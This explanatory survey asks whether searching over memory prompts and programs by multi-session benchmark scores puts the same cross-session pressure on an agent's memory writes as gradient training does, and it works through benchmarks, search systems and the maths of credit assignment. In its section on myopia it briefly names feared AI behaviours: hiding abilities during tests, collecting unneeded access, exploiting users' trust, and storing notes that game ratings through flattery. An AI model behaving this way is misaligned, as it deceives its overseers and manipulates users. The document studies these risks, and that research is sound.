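# Selecting memory-management prompts and architectures by multi-session benchmark performance

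## Memory across sessions, and two ways of improving it

An AI agent with persistent memory is a language model that can save notes in one session and read them in a later one. A session is one conversation or one attempt at a task. When a session ends, the agent keeps only what is in its memory store, which may be a text file, a database or a library of small programs. The agent's memory policy consists of the prompts, settings, code and model weights that determine what the agent saves and retrieves.

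Developers at first wrote memory policies by hand, but more recently they have begun using programs to search for better ones. Such a program runs many versions on a benchmark that spans many sessions and keeps those that score best. This process doesn't reward individual notes, but versions whose notes turn out to be useful later will tend to survive. The search may therefore push agents towards writing for the future, much as direct training would. People who work on AI safety are interested in whether it does.

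### What an agent carries from one session to the next

The store exists because an agent's language model is stateless, which means it works only from the text it is given and keeps no lasting record of earlier exchanges, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed in *EvoMemBench* (2026). The simplest remedy is to paste every past session into the prompt. That stops working once the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and it can work badly well before then. On questions adapted from the benchmark LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 32% right by reading the raw history and 52% with the memory system Mem0. But Gemini-3-Flash got 83% from the raw history alone, so for histories of moderate length a store may not do better than the raw text.

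*MemEvolve* (2025) divides any memory system into four operations: encode, store, retrieve and manage. An example shows what each one does. In session 1, on Friday 8 May, a user asks for help with an email to a manager and mentions in passing a dentist's appointment "three weeks from today, at three".

Encoding turns the exchange into an entry. A good encoder writes "Dentist, Friday 29 May, 3 pm". A poor one might copy "three weeks from today", which will point to the wrong day when read later, or omit the appointment because the session was mainly about the email. Storing saves the entry to the database, often with a numerical representation of its meaning so that later searches can find it. Managing means merging duplicates, condensing entries and forgetting. In session 5 the user mentions that the dentist has moved the visit to four o'clock, so the system must retire the old entry or the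 store will hold two times for one visit. Retrieval happens in session 9, on Tuesday 26 May, when the user types "When is my appointment this week?" The entry does not contain the word "appointment", so a keyword search may miss it, but a search by meaning should find it.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested two commercial assistants in August 2024 with 97 questions, asked after histories of three to six sessions. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 58% correctly, while the same model answered 92% correctly with the full history in its prompt. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chat went on, which is a failure of management. The other assistant, Coze, often failed to record what users had mentioned only indirectly, which is a failure of encoding.

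The note about the dentist doesn't help in session 1, where the agent could have written the email just as well without it. It becomes useful only eight sessions later. Similarly, agents that do tasks instead of chatting save a lesson, a shortcut or a reusable tool that helps with a later task.

### How LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure memory

To compare memory policies, developers need tests in which the questions come long after the facts. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe one of the most widely cited, LoCoMo, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They paired language-model agents, gave each agent a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, and had each pair chat over many sessions. Human annotators then edited the transcripts for consistency. The released set has 10 conversations of 19 to 32 sessions each, and 1,986 questions. The system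 under test reads the sessions without taking part in them, fills its memory store, and answers questions about the two speakers.

The questions come in five types. *AMA* (2026) counts 841 single-hop questions, which need one fact; 282 multi-hop, which combine several facts; 321 about time; and 96 open-domain, which also need common sense or world knowledge. The other 446 are adversarial. They typically attribute to one speaker something the other did, and the right response is to decline to answer.

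For the rest, the usual score is token F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If P is the share of words in the system's answer that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of words in the reference that also appear in the answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which runs from 0 to 1. The measure is quick to compute and repeatable, but crude. If the reference is "29 May at 4 pm", the wrong answer "29 May at 3 pm" shares four of five words and scores 0.8, while the correct answer "this Friday at four" shares only "at" and scores 0.22.

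Scorers treat the adversarial questions separately. EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, the documentation of a testing toolkit, lists a check for refusal alongside the F1 rule. Many researchers leave these questions out. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports results on the remaining 1,540, and *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) excludes the adversarial ones because they lack reference labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) kept all 1,986. The choice makes a large difference to the average. In the *EVOLVEMEM* tests by Liu, Ye and colleagues with GPT-4o, the memory system MemVerse scored 0.94 on adversarial questions and no more than 0.26 on any other type.

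The reference answers have faults too. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports 99 errors in the answer key for the 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. This is a blog audit and deserves less weight than a published replication, but if its count is roughly right, the last few points below a perfect LoCoMo score measure agreement with errors in the answer key.

LongMemEval is closer to how people use assistants, since its sessions are between a user and an AI. Wu and colleagues listed 164 user attributes, had a language model write background stories around them, and filtered and rewrote the resulting questions by hand until they had 500. They broke each answer into pieces of evidence and planted each piece in its own session, usually indirectly. For example, a simulated user who has bought a car asks about car insurance instead of announcing the purchase. They then shuffled these evidence sessions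 in with unrelated ones. The seven question types cover five abilities: extracting a fact, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and abstaining when the history doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o grades the answers, and it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. The benchmark comes in two standard lengths, S and M.

*Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) gives the sizes side by side:

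| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | LongMemEval-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| Average sessions per history | 27.2 | 50.2 | 501.9 |
| Average questions per history | 198.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Average tokens (word pieces) per history | 20,079 | 103,137 | 1,019,117 |

On both benchmarks, a memory system can write to its store before it sees any question, so a policy scores well only if it predicts what will matter. In LoCoMo, one store must serve nearly 200 questions about the same two people, so it helps to save a bit of everything, whereas a LongMemEval store serves a single question and most of its contents are never useful. Both are also fixed-transcript benchmarks, meaning that the conversations were written in advance and nothing the agent stores can change what the speakers say later.

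### Training the weights, or searching over the instructions

Given such a score, a developer can improve a memory policy by gradient training, which adjusts the weights of the model that manages the memory. Memory-R1, a 2025 system by Sikuan Yan and colleagues, does this with reinforcement learning. One model, the memory manager, looks at new information and decides whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. Another model answers questions from the resulting store. The training algorithm rewards correct answers and makes the choices that preceded them more probable, without anyone labeling individual entries as good or bad.

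*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026), a successor system, runs the same conversation several times and compares the runs. Each run's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four runs of the dentist conversation save the change to four o'clock, those two answer the question in session 9 correctly and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The algorithm then raises the probability of the text that the manager produced in the good runs and lowers it for the bad ones. That text includes the entry from session 5, even though no reward arrived in that session.

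The algorithm therefore rewards or penalizes early writes based on later answers, but it does so imprecisely. If a run fails in session 9 because of a bad deletion in session 3, the algorithm will also penalize a good entry from session 5. Working out which earlier action caused a later result is the problem of credit assignment. Yan and colleagues argue that memory makes it worse, because an agent's past writes become part of the environment in which it later acts. They say Memory-R1 relied mainly on rewards for final outcomes and did not address the problem across sessions. They instead score each session's writes by the questions that depend on that session, and also run single sessions repeatedly from an identical store. They train on histories of up to 32 sessions.

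Outer-loop search keeps the model's weights fixed and varies everything around the model, such as the prompt that tells it what to save, the number of entries to retrieve, and the code that merges duplicates. A candidate is one complete version of this setup. *MemEvolve* describes the process as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a candidate starts with an empty store and fills it while working through a batch of tasks under fixed rules. The outer loop then compares the candidates' results, keeps the best few, and generates new variants from them. (The term "inner loop" also covers the ordinary training of a learner, when an outside process compares the trained learners and decides which to keep.) Another language model, the proposer, usually writes the variants, often after reading logs of earlier failures, as in Liu and colleagues' EVOLVEMEM.

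Suppose one candidate for the dentist case has the instruction "save important facts about the user", and a second adds "turn relative dates into calendar dates, and replace an entry when the user corrects it". The second will answer more questions about time correctly, so its average will be higher and the outer loop will keep it. In the next round, the agent writes better entries about dentists and everything else with a date. The selection step does this without singling out any entry, by comparing two averages that may each rest on well over a thousand questions.

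### Myopia and cross-session pressure

Myopic training optimizes a system only for the current step or session and gives it no credit for later effects. If the horizon is one session, training makes an action in session 1 more or less likely based only on what happens in that session, even if the action also affects session 9.

Some safety researchers would like advanced AI systems to be myopic in roughly this sense. Many of the behaviours that worry them give something up now for a later benefit, such as hiding an ability during a test, collecting access rights that the current task does not need, or building up a user's trust in order to exploit it. A system with no stake in later sessions has no reason to do these things. It should also be easier to oversee, because whatever it is trying to bring about falls inside a session that a person can read from start to finish. A memory store works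 against this because it is built to let one session affect the next.

Myopic training does not guarantee myopic behaviour. A model that has learned from human writing has seen a great deal of planning, and may plan ahead whether or not its later training rewarded planning. Myopic training also gives an agent no credit for later effects, so the agent has no training incentive to record something for a later session, such as a dentist's appointment. Cross-session pressure is selection or training that favours a memory policy because of what its writes do in later sessions. It gives the agent a reason to write with those sessions in mind.

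The word "because" in that definition makes a causal claim, which can be tested. The test compares two policies that differ only in what they write, first with the store kept between sessions and then with it emptied at the end of each one. Any preference the process shows for one policy that disappears in the second comparison was due to cross-session pressure, while any that remains had another source. *MemEvolve* scores candidates on token use and speed as well as success, so a candidate may win partly because it uses fewer tokens or runs faster. The way the store is read must stay the same throughout, because a better search over the same entries also raises later scores without favouring any particular kind of write. EVOLVEMEM mostly adjusts retrieval and answering, and much of its improvement is of this kind. For gradient training, the equivalent test is to remove the rewards from later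 sessions and see whether the update to the early write changes.

Cross-session pressure need not be harmful. It produced the dentist's entry, which a user would be annoyed to lose. If the score in later sessions were a satisfaction rating, the same pressure could favour an entry such as "this user rates replies higher when they contain praise". The two entries differ in their content and in the score they were selected to raise. One can think that outer-loop search applies strong cross-session pressure and that its results so far are harmless, or that the pressure is weak and still worth watching.

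There are three answers to whether selecting prompts and architectures by multi-session scores puts the same cross-session pressure on memory writes as gradient training does. The first is that the pressure is the same, because both methods favour whatever writes raise later scores. The second is that selection applies a weaker and different pressure, because it gets so little information about individual writes and can change only what prompts, settings and code can express. The third is that the method matters less than the benchmark, and either method will apply whatever pressure the benchmark allows.

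## How searches over memory prompts and programs work

The right answer among the three depends partly on what a search can change and what information it gets from each trial. The searches in this section let the proposer rewrite different amounts of the memory policy, from the wording of a prompt to the whole program that implements the memory store.

### Prompts: GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes a search that rewrites an AI system's prompts while keeping its code and model weights fixed. It treats the system as modules, each with its own prompt, joined by ordinary code. In an agent with memory, one module might write the notes and another turn the user's question into a search query.

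GEPA divides its training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round it picks a parent from its pool of candidates and one of the parent's modules to revise, taking the modules in turn. It runs the parent on a small batch of feedback tasks and records every module's inputs and outputs. The proposer then receives the chosen module's current prompt, this record, the scores, and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria. It decides which parts of the prompt led to the failures and writes a new version. Agrawal and colleagues call this step reflective mutation.

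If the new version doesn't beat its parent on the same small batch, GEPA discards it. Otherwise it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every task in the selection set. (Some rounds merge two existing candidates instead of rewriting one.)

Prompts can become much longer this way. One module in a question-answering system started with a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of what the system had already found. GEPA's version fills most of a page. It says that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, instructs the module to search for what is missing, and includes an example. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the module should search for the population of the Madeira archipelago. A memory prompt such as "Save important facts about the user" could presumably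 grow into a page of rules about dates and corrections in the same way.

GEPA chooses parents in a way that protects specialists. Suppose it were tuning a note-taking prompt, and the selection set had only four questions:

| | First date | Second date | Hobby | Family | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Prompt C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

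A greedy search would always build on C, which has the best average. GEPA instead finds the best candidate for each question, drops any candidate that another one matches or beats on every question, and picks among the rest in proportion to how many questions they lead on. This is called Pareto selection, after the economics term for options that no alternative beats on every count. GEPA therefore builds on A half the time, and on B and C a quarter of the time each, so any instructions about dates in A's prompt remain available to later versions. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average, in this case C.

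Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including questions that require several documents, competition mathematics and fact checking. None of the tasks involves memory across sessions. GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer runs. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares runs within a group, much as Memory-R2 does. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimizer, by more than 10%.

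### Settings: EVOLVEMEM

EVOLVEMEM, by Liu and colleagues, searches over settings, mostly for retrieval and answering. The proposer can change how many entries each kind of search returns (3 to 30), how many reach the answering model (6 to 30), how to combine results from different searches, which of six answer styles to use, and whether a second model call checks the answer. It can also set any of these separately for each type of question. The search starts from a deliberately weak configuration that uses only keyword search and retrieves five entries.

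Each round has four steps. The system first evaluates the current settings by answering every question, and logs the question, its answer, the reference answer, the score and the retrieved entries. The proposer reads this log to diagnose what went wrong, using a list of common failures such as retrieving facts about the wrong person. It then proposes changes to particular settings. The last step is a guard against bad proposals. If f_r is the F1 score in round r and θ_r the settings that produced it, the guard picks the next settings θ_{r+1} by a rule with three branches:

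- If the score fell by more than one point (f_{r−1} − f_r > 0.01), it goes back to the best settings so far.
- If the score moved by less than half a point in two consecutive rounds, it makes a random change to θ_r, in case the search is stuck.
- Otherwise it applies the proposed change to θ_r, after moving any value that is out of range back to the nearest permitted one.

There is no pool here. One configuration is live at a time, with a copy of the best one held in reserve. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o, the search went as follows:

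| Round | Change | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keyword search only, five entries | 30.5 |
| 1 | Planning from the question's intent; several searches combined by rank | 35.8 |
| 2 | More varied results for inferential questions | 34.8, reverted |
| 3 | Entity swap for adversarial questions | 37.2 |
| 4 | Separate answer styles for each question type | 38.5 |
| 5 | Two question types split into sub-questions | 38.1 |
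| 6 | Finer styles for inferential questions; wider entity swap | 45.4 |
| 7 | Second check on doubtful answers; settings and context size retuned | 54.3 |

Entity swap removes people's names from the query and searches again by topic. About two thirds of the total gain came in the last two rounds. The drop in round 5 was too small to trigger the guard. The algorithm as printed also stops when a round improves F1 by less than half a point. That rule would have ended the search at round 2, so the run in the table must have followed a different one.

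Liu and colleagues follow one question, "What did Melanie and her family do while camping?", through a separate run on a single conversation. The correct answer is that they explored nature, roasted marshmallows and hiked. With the starting settings, the system found a different camping memory, about a meteor shower, and scored 0. Round 1 switched on search by meaning and doubled the context. The answer then listed the right activities but kept the meteor shower, and scored 0.44. Round 2 gave more weight to matching names and places and to recent entries, and the answer was perfect. But the average over all the questions had fallen by 5.4 points, so the guard rejected the new settings.

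Nothing in the table changes what the agent saves. EVOLVEMEM extracts entries from the conversations before the first round, and later rounds improve how it searches those entries. The one exception is that if the proposer concludes a question failed because the store lacks the fact, it can list the missing keywords, and the system adds entries about those keywords from the original conversations. A failed question can therefore lead directly to new entries, but the memory policy stays the same, and the agent would write up a new conversation just as before.

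EVOLVEMEM's final score was 54.3, against 43.2 for SimpleMem, an earlier system from the same group and the strongest of the six other systems Liu and colleagues tested. With GPT-5.1, the scores were 57.2 and 41.8. On MemBench, another memory benchmark, EVOLVEMEM scored 67.9% and the best alternative 57.1%, but this is a difference of only three samples out of 28. EVOLVEMEM's LoCoMo average also depends heavily on the adversarial questions, where it scored 0.94. Without them, the average would be about 0.43.

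Developers outside research groups can now run this kind of search. According to its release notes, the open-source package SimpleMem has included EVOLVEMEM's loop since 21 May 2026, and a developer can start it with one function call.

### Pipelines: Omni-SimpleMem

Liu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SimpleMem*, used AutoResearchClaw, an automated research system with 23 stages, as the proposer. They gave it SimpleMem's source code, let it change anything between the arrival of raw data and the final answer, and told it to extend SimpleMem from text to images, audio and video. AutoResearchClaw studies earlier results, forms a hypothesis, edits the code, runs the benchmark and decides what to do next.

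AutoResearchClaw keeps a change and proceeds if the score rises by at least 0.5%. If the result is ambiguous, it refines the same idea. After two declines in a row, it reverts the code and tries something else. Like EVOLVEMEM, it develops a single line of versions.

About 50 experiments in roughly 72 hours raised F1 on LoCoMo from 0.117 to 0.598. On Mem-Gallery, a benchmark of conversations with images, F1 rose from 0.254 to 0.797. Liu and colleagues report that bug fixes raised scores by 175%, architecture changes by 44%, and prompt changes by 188% on particular categories of question. Each of these gains exceeded the combined gain from all tuning of numerical settings.

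A large share of the rise from 0.117 to 0.598 came from bug fixes. Repairing a broken data pipeline makes every memory entry more useful, whatever it contains, so the rise is a poor guide to how strongly the search optimized the content of memory writes.

Before saving anything, the final system filters out silent stretches of audio, video frames that look like the one before, and text that largely repeats recent summaries. It gives each remaining item a short summary and a timestamp, and stores the original file separately. A language model also picks out people, places and events and records how they relate, so that the system can connect facts from different conversations. For retrieval, the proposer found that re-ranking the combined results of a search by meaning and a keyword search made answers worse. It settled on listing the matches by meaning first, then adding any that only the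 keyword search had found.

### Whole programs: MemEvolve and ALMA

In the other searches, the proposer writes the memory program itself. In *MemEvolve*, it may rewrite the code for all four operations: encoding, storing, retrieving and managing. Each candidate runs on 60 tasks, 40 of them new and 20 repeated from the previous round to keep scores roughly comparable. The proposer sees which tasks succeeded and how many tokens they used, and can replay any run to look for failed retrievals or useless entries. It describes the defects it finds in each operation, then produces three new designs. The published searches ran for three rounds and kept one design per round.

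Every store is empty at the start of a round, so a design passes on its code but none of its notes. A note can help its design survive only by improving later tasks in the same batch. The selection pressure is therefore fairly specific to cross-session usefulness, although each round has only 60 tasks.

MemEvolve gives the top rank to every candidate that no rival matches or beats on success rate, token use and latency together, then orders those candidates by success rate. When only one candidate survives, this is almost the same as ranking on success rate alone, because the candidate with the highest success rate always reaches the top rank and comes first within it. Token use and latency can matter only when candidates tie on success rate.

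MemEvolve tests memory systems on research tasks that require searching the web. With GPT-5-mini and the Flash-Searcher agent, a memory system that its search developed on the TaskCraft benchmark raised success rates on three others: from 69.1% to 73.3% on GAIA, from 69% to 74% on xBench-DeepSearch, and from 71.2% to 74.7% on WebWalkerQA. The largest gain was 17 points, for Kimi K2 on WebWalkerQA. What the agents saved changed substantially during the search. One search began with a design that could not store new experience. The design that won the first round recorded each run at four levels of detail, and the design from the last round also saved reusable tools and periodically cleaned up its stored memories.

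*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes ALMA, a system that discards much less. ALMA starts from an empty template and archives every design it tries, including the poor ones. At each step it draws up to five designs from the archive. A design's chance of being drawn rises with its success rate and falls each time it is drawn, but never reaches zero. GPT-5 reads the code and logs of the drawn designs, plans and writes new ones, and fixes errors in up to three attempts. Over 11 steps, this produced 43 designs for a benchmark.

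Weak designs are worth keeping because a useful part may not improve performance right away. In Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules, ALMA added checks on the properties of objects and a consistent way of recording where things are, without necessarily improving performance at the time. These parts contributed to the best design once a later version could also switch strategies.

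The score in ALMA is the success rate on new tasks after the store has filled up on earlier ones. Xiong and colleagues used four text-based games, with GPT-5-nano as the player:

| | No memory | ALMA |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Baba Is AI | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| MiniHack (dungeon exploration) | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Average | 6.1% | 12.3% |

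The best human-designed memory system averaged 8.6%. The gain on TextWorld is smaller than its standard error, so the average depends on the other games. The same designs also helped a stronger player, GPT-5-mini, whose success rate rose from 41.1% to 53.9%. That lessens the concern that such low success rates would ordinarily raise.

The designs saved what would help the agent in the next game of the same kind. For ALFWorld and TextWorld, they tended to save object locations and room layouts, and for Baba Is AI and MiniHack, strategies and plans.

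### One iteration of MSTAR on LoCoMo

*M★* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to conversations. Its system, MSTAR, develops a separate memory program for each kind of task. A program has three parts. The Schema lists the fields that an entry and a search query must have. The Logic is the code that stores and retrieves entries. The Instruction contains the agent's directions on what to extract from a session, how to phrase a query and how to answer, along with any standing advice for every prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini is the agent, and GPT-5.3-Codex is the proposer.

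The pool starts with three simple programs. One cuts the text into chunks of up to 500 characters and returns the five closest in meaning to the query. Another keeps everything and has a language model summarize whatever bears on the query. The last saves one general lesson and one specific fact from each session and returns them all, whatever the query. An iteration on LoCoMo then goes like this:

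1. **MSTAR picks a parent.** The probability of picking program i is exp(J_i/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole pool, where J_i is the program's score and the temperature τ is 0.15. At that temperature, MSTAR picks a program scoring 0.30 about 2.7 times as often as one scoring 0.15. Weaker programs still get a turn.
2. **The parent fills an empty store.** For each training session, the agent receives the Instruction, the Schema and the full text, and fills in one entry, which the Logic then saves. Suppose the dentist conversation were one of these sessions and the parent were the program that stores chunks. The store would then contain the user's own words, "three weeks from today, at three".
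3. **The agent answers five questions.** MSTAR draws a new set of five in every iteration. For each one, the agent writes a query, gets back at most 3,000 characters from the store, and answers. If the question is when the appointment is, the agent may well find the right chunk and still give the wrong day.
4. **The proposer writes a change.** It receives the program and two of the worse answers, each with its question, the expected answer and the text that came back from the store. It may also see sample entries, a log of how earlier changes affected scores, and other programs from the pool. In the dentist case, it might add a field for calendar dates and an instruction to convert relative ones.
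5. **MSTAR checks that the new program works.** A program that crashes, takes more than 60 seconds over a read or write, or calls a language model more than once in the process goes back to the proposer. After three failed repairs, MSTAR drops it.
6. **The child gets its score.** It starts with its own empty store, reads training sessions afresh and answers 25 fixed questions, the same ones for every program. Its average F1 is its score. It then joins the pool however badly it did.

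After 20 iterations, MSTAR returns the program with the best score on those 25 questions. The run on LoCoMo took about five hours and cost about $25.

On 100 further non-adversarial questions, the winning program reached an F1 of 0.459. Mem0, the best system Pan and colleagues compared it with, reached 0.373. GEPA scored 0.132 when it could only improve prompts, and 0.300 with a searchable store attached. The winning program's score was higher than the search's average of 0.421 over five complete runs, one of which scored slightly below Mem0. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that higher scores have been reported for SimpleMem and LightMem, both built specifically for long conversations.

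### What the evolved program asks the agent to save

The winning LoCoMo program is 425 lines long, and a reader can see which fields the agent fills in for each entry. There are seven: a short summary, the people discussed, organizations, activities, key facts, facts written as subject, verb and object, and exact names of things such as games and places. For the dentist conversation, the activities field might hold "dentist's appointment", and the subject-verb-object field "user has dentist's appointment". The program saves each entry in both an ordinary database and one that can be searched by meaning.

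The most revealing description is the one for the key-facts field, "Atomic factual statements useful for QA" (question answering). Nobody asks a question during the session in which the agent writes the entry, so this is plainly an instruction to save whatever will help with later questions.

The origin of that line is harder to determine. The proposer's prompt contained failed questions and their expected answers, which made it clear that the store was for answering questions. A good coding model might write such a line on its first attempt, before any selection. Selection could then have kept the line because it helped, or because it accompanied another change that helped.

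None of the program's fields is for dates, though a date can still be stored inside a key fact. On the 18 test questions about time, the evolved program scored 0.19, while the simple chunk-storing program it could have started from scored 0.29. On the largest category, with 55 questions, the evolved program scored 0.51 and the simple one scored 0.25. This is what one would expect from a search that rewards the average score. However, the published category scores for the evolved program work out to an average of about 0.41, not 0.459, so they may come from an earlier version. The gap on time questions could also be partly luck, since there were only 18 of them.

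Much of the program's code handles retrieval. The code combines search by meaning with word overlap, favours entries about the person in the question, takes at most two chunks from any one source, and lists likely facts before longer excerpts. As with EVOLVEMEM, some of the gain must come from finding entries more reliably.

### What receives a score

As in the dentist example, all of these systems score whole candidates and never an individual memory write. They differ in what they average:

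| | What the selection score averages | Where its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A small batch of tasks, then a larger selection set | Question answering, mathematics and other single-session tasks |
| EVOLVEMEM | The benchmark's questions | Conversations |
| Omni-SimpleMem | Questions on a small set of conversations | Conversations, some with images |
| MemEvolve | 60 tasks | Web research |
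| ALMA | Attempts at a set of game tasks | Four text-based games |
| MSTAR | 25 questions, for LoCoMo | Conversations, a household game, and medical, legal and financial questions |

An entry can therefore affect selection only by changing its program's average score. In MSTAR, an entry that turns one completely wrong answer into a right one adds 0.04 to that score, and an entry relevant to none of the 25 questions adds nothing. An average over so few questions is also noisy. Pan and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.386 to 0.535 for the winning program on the 100 test questions, and with 25 questions the interval would be about twice as wide. Comparisons between programs are less noisy than that width suggests because every program gets the same questions, but a program can still win by a margin that would disappear on a different set of 25.

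The proposer can use information that the score leaves out. It can examine a failed question and what the store returned, and conclude that the agent should have written something down several sessions earlier. Agrawal and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "implicit credit assignment". Only this step of the search can trace a particular failure to a particular earlier write, or to one that the agent never made. But the proposer's explanation may be wrong, and the score doesn't test it directly. Suppose the proposer attributes a failure to a missing date and adds a date field to the Schema. If the average score rises because the new version happens to retrieve names better, the search still keeps the date field.

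## The case that search and gradient training apply the same pressure

On one view, outer-loop search and gradient training differ only superficially, because both favour whatever writes go with high scores in later sessions. Search scores only whole candidates, while gradient training makes particular writes more or less probable, but neither needs a reward for each write.

Nobody appears to have made this argument about memory search specifically. Its parts come from reinforcement learning, evolutionary biology and essays on AI alignment. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman claims more generally that, under a few assumptions, evolution becomes gradient descent in the limit.

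### The shared objective

Let θ stand for everything that makes up a memory policy: prompts, settings, code and model weights. A run starts with an empty store, goes through all the sessions and ends with a score R, such as the share of later questions the agent answers correctly. R varies from run to run because conversations differ and the model's output is partly random. The objective is the average over all these possibilities:

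J(θ) = E[R], when the agent uses policy θ

Gradient training changes the weights in θ, and search changes the prompts, settings and code. Both try to raise J.

Suppose a developer compares two prompts like those in the dentist example. Prompt A is "save important facts about the user", and prompt B adds the rule about calendar dates. Date questions make up 20% of the questions in later sessions. With A, the agent gets 30% of them right, and with B it gets 80%. On all other questions it gets 60% right with either prompt. The expected scores are then:

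- J(A) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54
- J(B) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64

The two prompts' total scores differ by 10 points, but their scores within the writing session are the same because both prompts produce the same email to the manager. If the session score also penalized long outputs, A would score slightly higher, since B's entries are slightly longer. Selection within the session would then remove the date rule that selection on the total keeps.

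The 10-point gap also disappears if the developer empties the store after every session. It therefore counts as cross-session pressure in the causal sense.

### Gradient training with a single reward at the end

REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, is an example of gradient training that doesn't need rewards for individual memory writes. Suppose a run contains T choices a_1 to a_T, some of which are writes. Let π(a_t | h_t; θ) be the probability that the agent makes choice a_t after the history h_t. The probability p of a complete run is the product of these probabilities and those of everything the agent doesn't choose, such as the user's messages.

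J is the sum of p × R over all possible runs. To differentiate it, one uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the user's side drops out because those terms don't contain θ. This leaves:

∇J(θ) = E[ R × Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | h_t; θ) ]

The single score R multiplies the whole sum, so a write in session 1 gets the same multiplier as an answer in session 9.

This sounds too crude to work, since a run can score well in spite of a bad write. But the errors cancel on average. Take a yes-or-no choice z, where z = 1 if the agent records dates and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probability of recording them be q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of the log probability is then z − q, and the expected update is

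E[R(z − q)] = Cov(R, z)

That is the covariance between recording dates and the final score, which is positive if runs that record dates tend to score higher. A write that doesn't affect the score has a covariance of zero, because it is rewarded in lucky runs and penalized in unlucky ones, and these effects balance out.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019) describes the same thing in words in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, credit a reward to every action that came before it. Good actions still get more credit on average, but the estimate is much noisier than it would be if each reward were matched to the actions that caused it.

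Suppose an agent begins each run by adopting either prompt A's habits or prompt B's, each with probability q = 0.5. The covariance is the gap in scores times q(1 − q), which is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. The update makes B's habits more likely.

### Scoring whole policies

Evolution strategies are a family of search methods that never look at individual actions. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each trial adds random noise to the weights, plays a whole episode and reports one number. If ε is a set of draws from a standard normal distribution and σ is the size of the noise, the method follows this gradient:

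∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[ J(θ + σε) ε ], where J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)]

The derivation is the same as for REINFORCE, except that the agent's only "choice" is the entire policy, drawn once before the run begins. The derivative of the policy's log probability is ε/σ. Since the noise ε averages zero, the right-hand side is again a covariance, between ε and the score.

Suppose one weight controls how readily the agent records dates, and σ is 0.1. Raising the weight by 0.1 gives a score of 0.62, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.60. The estimated slope is (1/0.1) × (0.62 − 0.60)/2 = 0.1, so the method raises the weight without any information about which note helped with which question.

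J_σ is a blurred version of J, in which each policy's value is an average over its neighbours. *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019) notes that the estimate is therefore biased with respect to the original objective, but that the bias doesn't hinder optimization in practice. Salimans and colleagues matched the final performance of A3C, a leading reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, on most Atari games, but needed 3 to 10 times as much data.

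They also give a reason to expect whole-policy scores to do relatively well when payoffs are distant. In REINFORCE, the variance of the gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions in an episode, because every action adds its own noise. In evolution strategies, the corresponding term doesn't depend on the number of actions. (It can grow with the number of weights the method has to tune.)

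Developers often reduce the noise in policy-gradient training by discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount of 10% per session, a reward in session 9 counts for only 43% of its value when the algorithm credits it to a write in session 1. Salimans and colleagues point out that discounting biases the gradient when actions have long-lasting effects, as memory writes are meant to. Selection scores the whole policy and needs no discount, so it may account for later rewards better than gradient training does.

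### How a trait spreads among candidates

Evolution strategies vary numbers, but most memory searches vary text and code. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, applies to a population of anything that can be copied. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to put natural selection and gradient descent into a single formula. In its usual form it is:

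Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of a trait. For "records dates", z is 1 if a prompt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the average z̄ is the share of candidates that have it. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a candidate leaves divided by the average number. Δz is the difference in z between a candidate and its copies. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes made during copying.

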